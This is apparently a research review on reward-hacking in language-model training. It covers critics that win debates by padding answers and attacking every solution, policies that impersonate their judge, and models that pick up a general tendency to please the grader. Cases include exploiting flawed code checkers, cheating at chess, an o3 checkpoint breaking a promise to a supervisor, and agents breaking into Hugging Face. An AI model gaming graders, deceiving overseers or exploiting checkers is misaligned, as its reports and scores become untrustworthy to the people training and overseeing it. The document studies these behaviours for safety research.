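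Inventing a quotation works on many questions even though the quotation differs each time, much like the made-up rules that fooled GPT-4.1 in the previous section. A rebuttal lets the proposer say that the quotation is false. This may be why rebuttals helped here but made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critics had not been trained to win and presumably bluffed less.

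### The small reward gap

As the first section noted, the gap in reward between training and validation problems was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key. A universal hack would produce this pattern.

A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues makes that explanation more plausible. They trained on a random fifth of the problems, so the policy saw each one more often. With the answer key, training reward rose faster but validation reward ended up lower, and the gap between them widened much more than it did with the judge and no critic. They conclude that learning to convince or hack a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems. They tentatively suggest that the judge's exploitable errors "may be more invariant across all questions", while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few hackable questions in a training set could have an outsized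 effect.

The proposer's hacks can't be the whole explanation, because debate's reward gap was also much smaller than RLVR's, even though the judge's MCC was stable and the proposer no longer impersonated anyone. The gap may also be smaller because a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers will understate any difference in accuracy between the two sets.

### How the critic hacked the judge

The successful debate runs all had word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote much longer responses and soon won on almost every question by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They believe judge-hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players.

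Writing at length is close to a universal judge-hack, because a critic can do it whatever the question or solution. The difference is that it would make the judge reject correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. The policy could solve almost two-thirds of the problems from the start, so when the critic quickly came to win nearly every time, it was presumably getting many correct solutions rejected. Nobody measured how much length alone contributed.

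The word limits prevented the critic from taking over, but they didn't make it honest. In some runs, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious errors. This critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It developed the same habits as a critic told to argue against every solution, including quibbling about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

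The critic also benefits from moving second, because it can adapt to the solution while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Telling the truth may also be a slower way to win. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a frozen proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. This suggests that it could learn to recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge.

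### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

A critic's hack doesn't always stop the proposer from improving. In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. With debate, the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose, and it stayed between the accuracy of a policy trained without an opponent and that of one trained on the answer key. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the proposer and then attack the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from one random seed.

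The two trends are compatible because the training compares solutions to the same question. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these figures to 30% and 10%. If three-quarters of the solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 85% to 45%. But a right solution is still three times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. The difference in reward disappears only when the critic wins almost every time, and training then stops improving the proposer. This may have happened in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits.

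Google DeepMind got a similar result when it prompted the critic to mislead the handicapped judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct this. The judge's MCC was lower than in ordinary debate, but the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to task difficulty. Before training, Wells and colleagues' policy had nearly mastered both solving the problems in its dataset and judging solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the policy's weights.

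An easy dataset could also explain some of the critic's behaviour. If nearly every solution is right, honest criticism is rarely rewarded, while a trick that gets right solutions rejected is rewarded nearly every time. But Google DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge on hard problems until the word limits stopped it. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several hundred words per turn, well above Google DeepMind's limit of 150. The studies therefore disagree less about unrestricted critics than their headline results suggest.

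How much the critic's tricks matter depends partly on what happens after training. Google DeepMind plans to keep only the proposer's first answer. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the proposer's first answers become more correct. But the same weights produce both roles, so bluffing learned as the critic could spread to the proposer. The late solutions they describe show no sign of this, although the proposer picked up the critic's style in its rebuttals to the handicapped judge.

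### What word limits cost

A critic limited to 150 words can point out a wrong sign or a missing case but may not have room to explain a subtle error, and Kenton and colleagues worry that the judge will miss such errors as a result. In their experiments, runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy, so extra words made little difference within that range. They couldn't test whether a much longer honest critique would help, because without a limit the critic used the space to hack the judge. Debate still scored 2.6 points below RLVR, and nobody knows how much of that gap was due to the limits.

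The drawback would probably be greater on other tasks. An error in a competition problem is often a single bad step, but a fault in a long piece of research or an AI agent's work may depend on several passages that are far apart. Finding a suitable limit also took some trial and error, and the experimenters could check that accuracy held up by using an answer key. Developers training on open-ended tasks would have no answer key, but they would still have some warning of the crudest hack, since a critic that suddenly wins almost every debate is easy to notice.

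Other changes to the rules have had little success so far. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions without a critic, the policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked one that read a single solution. Breaking solutions into short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy decline faster. Allowing draws in debates was no better than having no critic.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a more elaborate design in which the proposer splits its claim into smaller ones and a second model estimates how likely each is to be true. They report in their abstract that the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But the proposer hardly changed during training, and the players were small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether this design would encourage hacking.

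A more promising approach is to reward the critic only for true objections. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one fault, such as a false statement in a biography or a test that a program would fail, and an external validator checks whether it is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the proposer earns 0. Otherwise the proposer earns 1 and the critic earns 0. Writing in capitals earns the critic nothing, so the method needs no word limit to discourage it.

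The method worked well on short biographies. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached a factual precision of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every fact and 0.723 for one that used a learned reward model. It also needed less than a fifth as many checks as the method that checked every fact. But the validator compared each claim with Wikipedia, which gives a definite result, as does running a test on a program. For a claim that a program is hard to maintain or an argument is misleading, the validator would probably have to be another AI judge, which the critic could learn to hack.

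## Whether training spreads a trick or a tendency to please the grader

By the end of Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, nearly every solution contained comments in which the policy impersonated its judge. The policy may have learned these comments as a stock phrase, or it may have learned to work out who would read the solution and what would convince them, and used the comments because they worked on this judge. In the second case, it could use a completely different hack on another judge or another kind of question.

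"Grader" here means anything that scores a model's output, including an AI judge, a set of tests or a person. A fixed trick works only on graders with the weakness it exploits, but a model in the habit of working out what the grader rewards can find a new hack wherever the old one fails. Someone looking for one repeated behaviour might then find dozens that look unrelated but have the same cause.

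### Hacking without seeking, and seeking without hacking

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the conclusion.

Meinke's example of hacking without seeking is a well-known AI that played a boat-racing game and spun in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a reward model, so it can't have been reasoning about one. For seeking without hacking, Meinke imagines a coding model that notices it could hard-code the answers to its unit tests, but doesn't, only because it thinks a grader would probably catch it. If it had concluded that hard-coding would earn more reward and gone ahead, it would have been both seeking and hacking.

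Several of the judge-hacks in earlier sections could easily be like the boat. Zhao and colleagues' policy, for example, could have found its two-word answer by accident. The refusals that fooled GPT-4.1 are harder to classify, because inventing a rule to suit each request takes some understanding of it.

The definition of a universal judge-hack applies to one behaviour at a time, so it can miss reward-seeking. Suppose a policy predicts that its judge will favour citations in history essays and neat layouts in mathematics, so it invents citations for the essays and tidies the layout of the mathematics. Neither behaviour raises acceptance on most questions, so neither is universal, yet the policy may be hacking on nearly all of them. A filter for invented citations would stop one behaviour but leave the tendency to seek reward. If the judge could not be fooled, the same policy would have to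 give right answers to have them accepted.

### Hacks that carry over to other kinds of task

If a model learns to hack one kind of task and then hacks another where the original trick is useless, it must have learned something broader than the trick. Researchers tested this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using multiple-choice tasks with flawed rewards. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every prompt five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-reward answer to each. They trained it on four datasets, which rewarded hacks such as telling people what they want to hear. This training made the model hack 2.6 times as often on four other datasets.

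The increase ranged from one percentage point, on a task about managing someone's email, to 19 points, on a task about choosing between two programs. One program was a good solution that failed a faulty test, and the other was a list of if-statements written to pass the tests, so flattery doesn't help with that choice. After training, the model also referred more often in its private reasoning to how someone would evaluate its answer. This fits a tendency to please the grader, though GPT-3.5 Turbo is now a very old model.

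*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of hacking and found wider transfer. The dataset has 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of harmless task. In each, a user asks for something, such as an email, and explains how they will score it, perhaps by checking for polite phrases. The assistant then gives a poor response that scores well.

After training on these dialogues, GPT-4.1 preferred graders who were likely to overlook bad work. When it had to write its own reward function, it tended to write one that gave the maximum score. It also tried to cheat in 94% of chess games by finding a weakness in the game's code and faking a win. None of these hacks resembles padding an email with polite phrases. The model had become more willing to cheat at chess but worse at it. When the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, its success rate fell from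 27% before training to 8% after. Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to the single-reply format of the training data, because a control model trained without hacks got worse in a similar way.

The user announced the scoring rule in every training dialogue, so the model may have learned mainly to follow announced rules to the letter, though that can't easily explain its preference for careless graders. The larger problem is that Taylor and colleagues supplied the hacks themselves. Their results show that training on examples of hacking can produce a general tendency, but reinforcement learning on a policy's own attempts might not.

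EleutherAI separated willingness from ability more directly. Its test environment contains about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checking program. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a specific string as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

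| Model after fine-tuning | New exploits found when told to look | New exploits used without being told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen were equally good at finding new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often when nobody had asked it to. The fine-tuning seems to have taught GPT-OSS to treat exploiting the checker as part of the task, and Qwen to treat it as something to do on request. The comparison covers one model from each family and doesn't explain why they differ.

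EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. To detect hacking, it compared the rewards from a flawed checker and a secure one. The difference between them grew about five times more slowly than the flawed checker's reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker had missed. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned to hack so slowly because it doesn't readily carry hacking over from one problem to another. If so, the tendency to hack affects how fast a policy learns individual tricks, as well as how far they spread.

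### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments shows that thinking about a grader caused the models to hack. GPT-OSS might instead have learned a general tendency to take shortcuts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model is a reward-seeker by changing what it believes its grader rewards. If it is, its behaviour should change too.

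An experimenter could state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models sometimes recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference over the stated grader's because it thought the real graders would reward that. A reader who looked only at the model's choice would mistake this for evidence against reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on invented documents, including news articles, academic papers and company memos, set in a world where the belief is true. In one such world, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to programs that build lists with a comprehension (a compact Python expression) than to programs that use a for-loop. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, because a model might copy the response. This was a sensible precaution, since Anthropic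 has found that documents which merely discuss its Claude models' tendency to reward-hack can make a model hack more or less often.

Changing one belief turned out not to be enough. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and started writing comprehensions. A model that wanted to please users could likewise infer that users share the grader's taste. The researchers therefore gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences. They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped, and calculated

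$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{rival wants } \neg f) - R(\text{grader wants } \neg f,\ \text{rival wants } f)$$

where R is the share of outputs with feature f, such as a comprehension, and ¬f is its opposite. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the rival and zero if it ignores both. The rivals were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control.

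To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader was set against the users. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training may have been too weak to reverse this. A change in the gap is more reliable than its absolute size, because one authority's documents may be more convincing than another's.

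### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run in the development of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

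On average, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and weaker on some others, including a set of longer programming exercises.

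The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In a task called Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
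|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. The most natural explanation is that the checkpoint already assumed graders reward finished tasks. In one transcript, it recalls the leadership's rule against deception, then reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest refusal. It promises not to use the tool and then uses it.

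If reinforcement learning had only made o3 determined to finish its tasks, with no thought of a grader, that would explain the 87% but not the 9%. In the second condition, the leadership wanted the task finished, but the checkpoint usually kept its promise because it believed the grader valued honesty. This result held up on another task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. A drive to finish tasks also wouldn't make a model switch from double to single quotation marks.

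Someone reading the models' reasoning could have missed the change. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, graders came up in 30% to 32% of transcripts from both the early and late checkpoints. Earlier work on the same run, however, had found that reasoning about graders increased.

This is good evidence that the tendency grew during training, but it comes from one run and mostly from short tasks, and the beliefs were about an automated code grader. To know whether judge-hacking spreads this way, we would need to repeat the measurement on a policy before and after training against an AI judge, and nobody has done that.

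### From editing tests to pleasing graders

Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing their unit test files. Averaged over the three rivals, the grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original.

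The documents did not mention editing test files, and comprehensions were unrelated to the cheating. A narrow habit of editing files would not have made either model respond more to a grader's preferences about Python style. This is the best evidence so far that learning to hack can strengthen a general tendency to please the grader.

Kimi's smaller increase fits Redwood's impression that the model had learned less from the training. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company. A small gap may therefore mean that a model isn't much of a reward-seeker, or that the documents don't match what it has learned about who grades it.

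### No effect in Olmo 3

For a project on ARENA, a course in AI safety research, vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, a model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 had published copies of the model from before and after its RLVR stage, so anyone could test whether that stage increased reward-seeking. In vigji's experiment, it didn't. vigji released the code, the documents and all the test outputs. Apollo Research has released its documents too, but other researchers can't get the o3 checkpoints.

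The two experiments differ most obviously in their training. The o3 checkpoints came from a production run at OpenAI, which may have been much longer and more varied than Olmo's. One reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' forum post about their paper, suggested that a model learns concepts such as tests and evaluators in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning strengthens them whenever they help to earn reward. OpenAI's training tasks are probably varied enough for this to happen often. On that view, Olmo might become a reward-seeker with more training on a wider range of tasks.

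Ai2 later continued the reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1, according to its *Olmo 3* (2025). *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that the extra training roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter model mentioned that it might be taking a test. This doesn't contradict vigji, because noticing a test is different from acting on what the test rewards. But it shows that RLVR can change how Olmo reasons about evaluation, and the longer-trained model would be worth testing for reward-seeking.

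The method may also have failed on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could just be the result of a poor setup. They updated all of o3's weights, whereas vigji trained small add-on modules called adapters. Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because the gpt-oss experiments used them too.

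To find out, researchers could try the same documents and recipe on an Olmo model that is known, or at least likely, to be a reward-seeker. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a candidate, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo that learned to reward-hack during reinforcement learning and became misaligned in other ways. If the method found a large grader gap in that model but none in the ordinary Olmo, the result for the ordinary Olmo would be much more convincing.

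The two findings are compatible for now. EleutherAI's results show that two families of models can respond very differently to the same examples of hacking, so there is no reason to expect one answer for all models. But Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently" looks too strong if it applies to models like Olmo 3.

### Which observations would separate a trick from a tendency

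The method used on o3 could also test a judge-hack. Suppose a policy has learned to end 90% of its solutions by announcing that an independent check confirmed the result. An experimenter would teach one copy that the judge rewards such announcements and users dislike them, and another copy the reverse. If the announcement is a fixed habit, both copies should keep making it in about 90% of solutions. If it comes from a tendency to please the judge, the second copy should mostly drop it and may start doing something else that it predicts the judge will reward.

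The table compares this with some other changes an experimenter could make.

| Change | If the policy learned a fixed trick | If the policy learned to please the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The policy comes to believe that the judge dislikes the trick | The trick continues | The trick stops, and another may replace it |
| The policy gets a new kind of task where the trick can't work | It doesn't hack, or repeats the trick to no effect | It looks for a hack that suits the task |
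| The policy comes to believe that nobody is grading | The trick continues | The trick loses its purpose |
| A judge that rejects the trick replaces the old one, and the policy doesn't know | The trick continues | The trick continues until the policy finds out |

Replacing the judge is the easiest of these experiments but the least informative, because a reward-seeking model can respond only to a change it knows about. Further training against the new judge wouldn't distinguish a trick from a tendency to please the grader either, because one trick can replace another without any reasoning about the judge, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning string.

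New kinds of task are more informative. Meinke argues that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, worked out the break-in as a way to score well. Training had surely never rewarded a break-in there, so the agents can't have been repeating an action that had earned reward before.

A policy's behavior when nobody is grading is harder to interpret. A trick might disappear outside training because the policy has no grader to please, or because the prompts lack something that triggered it in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which a reader quotes under the forum post, contains evidence for both explanations. Suppressing the model's internal representation of being graded reduced some coding habits that graders encouraged, mostly in style and presentation. But making the training tasks look more like ordinary use also changed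 some of these habits considerably, while reducing the model's awareness of grading only modestly. Some of the habits therefore evidently depended on the setting as well as on awareness of grading.

Even the test with opposing beliefs can mislead if the policy doesn't recall the documents during the task. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* reports that models often answered correctly when asked what the grader likes but didn't recall it during a task, perhaps because they were concentrating on the work. A reward-seeker that doesn't recall the judge's new preference will keep using its old trick and look like a policy that learned the trick by rote. The experimenter therefore needs to check recall during the task, for instance by looking for the new belief in the policy's reasoning.

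The same list of problems suggests a possibility between the two, in which a model learns that graders check for X on one kind of task and for Y on another. It would then use a different trick on each familiar kind of task, and would change tricks if its beliefs about a grader changed. On an unfamiliar task, it might have no idea what the grader wants and do nothing unusual. To detect this policy, an experimenter would have to change the model's beliefs about the graders of familiar tasks as well as test it on unfamiliar ones.

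## How to measure universal judge-hacking in a full training run

If training selects for universal judge-hacks, a policy that gains undeserved approval on its training questions should gain nearly as much on questions it has never seen, and one behaviour should account for most of the gain. Researchers could test this by tracking how often the judge accepts wrong answers on both sets of questions, moving a suspected trick from one answer to another, comparing training with best-of-N selection, and repeating the run with more or fewer questions. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare training with best-of-N. The other three tests and the details of that comparison are this reference's own proposals, based partly on published experiments.

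### The universal share

Before training, the experimenter splits the questions at random, trains on one part and holds back the rest. The answer key stays out of the reward, as in Zhou's hidden-anchor audit. At regular checkpoints, the policy writes new answers to questions from both parts, and the experimenter records the share w of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts:

$$w = (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{FPR}$$

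The universal share is the rise in w on held-out questions divided by the rise on training questions:

$$U = \frac{w_{\text{held-out}}(t)-w_{\text{held-out}}(0)}{w_{\text{train}}(t)-w_{\text{train}}(0)}$$

Suppose that accepted wrong answers rise from 10% to 40% of all answers on the training questions and from 10% to 34% on the held-out questions. The rises are 30 and 24 percentage points, so U is 24/30, or 0.8. This means that four-fifths of the rise on the training questions also appeared on questions outside the training set. Question-specific hacks are the most likely cause of the other six points.

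The calculation leaves out right answers because real skill carries over to new questions too. Google DeepMind's small gap between training reward and held-out reward could therefore come from hacking, skill or both. The invented figures below show how little we can learn from the judge's pass rate. They are the same for training and held-out questions, and in every case the judge accepts 90% of right answers.

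| Policy | Judge's pass rate | Right answers | Wrong answers that the judge accepts (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| After learning mathematics | 69% | 70% | 6% |
| After learning a universal hack | 69% | 40% | 33% |

Neither trained policy has a reward gap, and their pass rates are identical. They differ only in the last two columns, which come from the answer key.

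Changes in accuracy can distort the universal share. In the first example, suppose the policy starts with 40% of its answers right. If accuracy stays there, the false-positive rate rises from 17% to 67% on training questions and from 17% to 57% on held-out ones, and the ratio of the rises is again 0.8. But if the policy also memorises some right answers, raising its accuracy on training questions to 50%, the false-positive rate there is 80% and the ratio is 0.63. Both versions of the ratio are worth reporting.

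The estimate also needs many questions, because it divides one noisy difference by another. With 500 questions in each set, and one answer to each before and after training, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.8 runs from about 0.6 to 1.0. With 5,000 questions, it narrows to about 0.73 to 0.87. If accepted wrong answers rise by only two or three percentage points during training, noise makes the ratio nearly meaningless.

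The run must also train the policy on each question several times. In a single-pass run like Zhao and colleagues', a training question is almost as new to the policy as a held-out one, so U will be close to 1 whatever the policy has learned.

Mistakes by an automatic answer checker can look like a universal hack. Lyu and colleagues' checker agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 answers. In the other five, the policy had given the right answer but hadn't put it in the required box. If a policy gradually stopped using the box while its judge kept accepting its answers, the checker would mark more of the accepted answers wrong on both sets of questions, even though the mathematics was correct. Researchers should therefore check a sample by hand at both the start and the end of training.

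Lyu and colleagues' measure of exploitation is close to the numerator of U, but it counts only answers that match one of their 14 patterns. The universal share has to count all accepted wrong answers, including those with no recognisable trick, so even a share of 1 doesn't show that the policy learned a single behaviour. It might have learned several tricks, or a general ability to make plausible mistakes.

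### Finding a behaviour to test

To show that one behaviour is responsible, the experimenter first has to identify a candidate. Rules that search for known tricks can be extremely accurate. Lyu and colleagues' rules correctly classified all 6,123 examples in a collection of hacks and raised no false alarms on 12,500 genuine solutions. But the rules can't detect tricks beyond the fourteen they cover, and Lyu and colleagues warn that larger policies may learn such tricks.

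Researchers have a better way to test detectors that don't know what to look for. Wang and colleagues, who planted artificial biases in a judge, built an environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. One judge grades each answer against the rubric, and a second looks for the planted feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

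$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where r_clean is the first judge's score and b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. Since the experimenters record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts earning the bonus instead of writing better answers. The clean score still comes from an AI judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, so it may have biases that nobody planted.

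Wang and colleagues count hacking as having started when the average reward exceeds the average clean score by a set amount and the planted feature appears in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the score gap and from 15% to 30% for the share of answers, and used the starting step that came up most often. Six of the eight planted biases led to hacking, starting between steps 68 and 478. The other two, a bonus for blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and one for a particular format in health answers, did not lead to hacking.

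Some of these dates are much more certain than others. For one bonus on health answers, all 12 combinations put the start between steps 91 and 95. For a three-part format in the instruction-following task, the estimates range from step 301 to step 443, because the policy adopted the format gradually. Any comparison of the policy before and after hacking should leave a wide margin between the two.

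Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the hacks from the training logs. They gave it the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted biases. It could compare early answers with late ones, write its own analysis code and narrow down the period when a change began. The best version dated the six hacks with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of them.

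The simpler monitor probably failed because it judged each step separately. Self-praise in a single answer is easy to dismiss unless other answers show that the policy never praised itself at step 50 and nearly always does at step 500. But all six test runs contained a hack, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without one.

A detector can also date a hack correctly but misidentify it. One general-purpose coding agent dated the self-praise hack in the instruction-following task to step 490, close to the true step of 478, but identified it as structured formatting. Another dated a word-repetition hack to step 150, within the reference range of 115 to 161, but identified it as longer answers. An experimenter therefore still has to test the detector's description as a hypothesis.

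CHERRL could also be used to calibrate the universal share. U should be close to 1 when the same word earns a bonus on every question, and much lower when each question rewards a different word, provided each question comes up often enough for the policy to learn its word. If the measurement can't distinguish these two runs, it would be of little use on a judge with unknown weaknesses.

### The transplant test

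The transplant test adds a suspected trick to some wrong answers and removes it from others to see whether the judge's verdict changes. The experimenter first takes wrong answers that the policy wrote before training, on questions unrelated to those where the trick was first noticed, and adds only the trick. The judge grades both versions, and the difference in acceptance rate is the hack gain defined in the first section. The experimenter then takes wrong answers from the trained policy, removes the trick and has the judge grade them again.

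| Effect of adding the behaviour | Effect of removing it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises on most questions | Acceptance falls | The behaviour is a universal hack and explains at least part of the policy's gain |
| Acceptance rises on most questions | Little change | The judge has the weakness, but something else in the trained policy's answers also fools it |
| Little change | Acceptance falls | The behaviour works only in combination with something else the policy learned |
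| Little change | Little change | The behaviour became common without fooling the judge |

The size of the fall also shows how much of the increase the trick explains. Suppose training raised the false-positive rate on held-out questions from 20% to 60%, and deleting a closing announcement from all the policy's wrong answers lowers it to 30%. The announcement then accounts for about 30 of the 40 points. The other 10 must come from something else, perhaps a second trick or more plausible mistakes.

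Removing the trick only from answers that have already fooled the judge can exaggerate its effect, because many judges give varying verdicts on the same answer. If a judge accepts borderline answers half the time, it will reject about half of the accepted ones when it grades them again unedited. Experimenters can avoid this by editing every wrong answer that contains the trick, including those the judge rejected, or by having the judge regrade unedited copies as a control.

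Other judges always give the same verdict on the same answer. With only one wrong answer per question, adding a trick either changes the verdict or doesn't, so a trick that raised acceptance by 40 percentage points on every question would appear to work on only 40% of questions. Testing ten different wrong answers per question would distinguish a trick that works fairly often on every question from one that always works on a minority of questions.

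The wording of the trick should come directly from the trained policy, because a paraphrase might fail where the original works. Lyu and colleagues found that the judge's acceptance rate for a particular string could differ by up to 67 points from the average for similar strings. A neutral sentence of the same length is a useful control, since any extra text might affect the verdict. If a language model does the editing, someone has to check that it hasn't also corrected the answer, which may have happened in Su's test of formatting.

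Adding the trick to right answers as well would show whether it makes the judge more lenient in general or specifically hides errors. Cai and colleagues found that explanations can make a judge more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

Lyu and colleagues ran experiments similar to both halves of the test. Their audit of strings covers the half that adds a trick, for tricks that replace the whole solution. Their runs with a blocked pattern are a kind of removal, but blocking a trick during training shows what the policy would have learned instead, rather than how much the trick contributed to the policy's success. Measuring that contribution requires removing the trick from finished answers.

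Some behaviours, such as a confident tone, may run through every sentence of an answer, so removing them would mean rewriting the whole solution. In that case, the method suggested earlier for plausible mistakes, exchanging wrong answers between policies, could replace the transplant. Its results would be harder to interpret, because each policy would be defending an error it might not have made.

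### Training and best-of-N at the same win rate

Arcadia Alignment intends to compare its best-of-N measurements with full training runs, partly to study generalisation between questions, but hasn't published a design. Comparing the two at equal judge win rates seems best, because Arcadia Alignment expects the relationship between accuracy and win rate to carry over from selection to training. Matching on the number of samples or on KL divergence would compare them at very different win rates.

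The experimenter trains a policy against the judge, without a critic, and saves copies as its win rate rises. For each copy, they find the n at which best-of-n on the starting policy reaches the same win rate on the same held-out questions. This step takes little compute with Arcadia Alignment's formula, which gives results for many values of n from one pool of answers. The experimenter can then compare the two sets of answers for accuracy and for the suspected trick.

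The invented policy in the first section shows what a universal hack could look like in this comparison. Before training, it got 40% of unseen questions right and the judge accepted 48% of its answers. If the acceptance rate is the same on every question, drawing two answers and keeping an accepted one gives a win rate of

$$1-(1-0.48)^2 \approx 73\%$$

After training, a policy that ends every solution with the false announcement has almost the same win rate, 72%.

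| Answers | Judge's win rate | Accuracy | Answers with the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 48% | 40% | 1% |
| Best of two from the starting policy | 73% | 57% | About 1% |
| Trained policy | 72% | 40% | 100% |

Best-of-N selection raises accuracy here because most of the answers this judge accepts are right, but training on the announcement does not. Using best-of-N to predict the trained policy's accuracy would have overestimated it by 17 points.

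Real results are unlikely to be this clear. Training can also teach the policy mathematics, which selection can't, so a trained policy might hack the judge on most questions and still be more accurate than best-of-N at the same win rate. Gao and colleagues saw a higher peak in true quality with reinforcement learning than with selection. The last column matters because a trick that is rare in the selected answers but common in the trained policy's answers at the same win rate must have spread during training, whatever happened to accuracy.

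Both methods need the same judge in the same format. Arcadia Alignment mostly used a judge that answers in one token, whereas a realistic training run would probably use one that reasons first. When Arcadia Alignment let its Qwen judge reason on the programming problems and graded each transcript eight times, most results barely changed. The exception was that accuracy increased in the condition without a critic, which is the condition this comparison uses.

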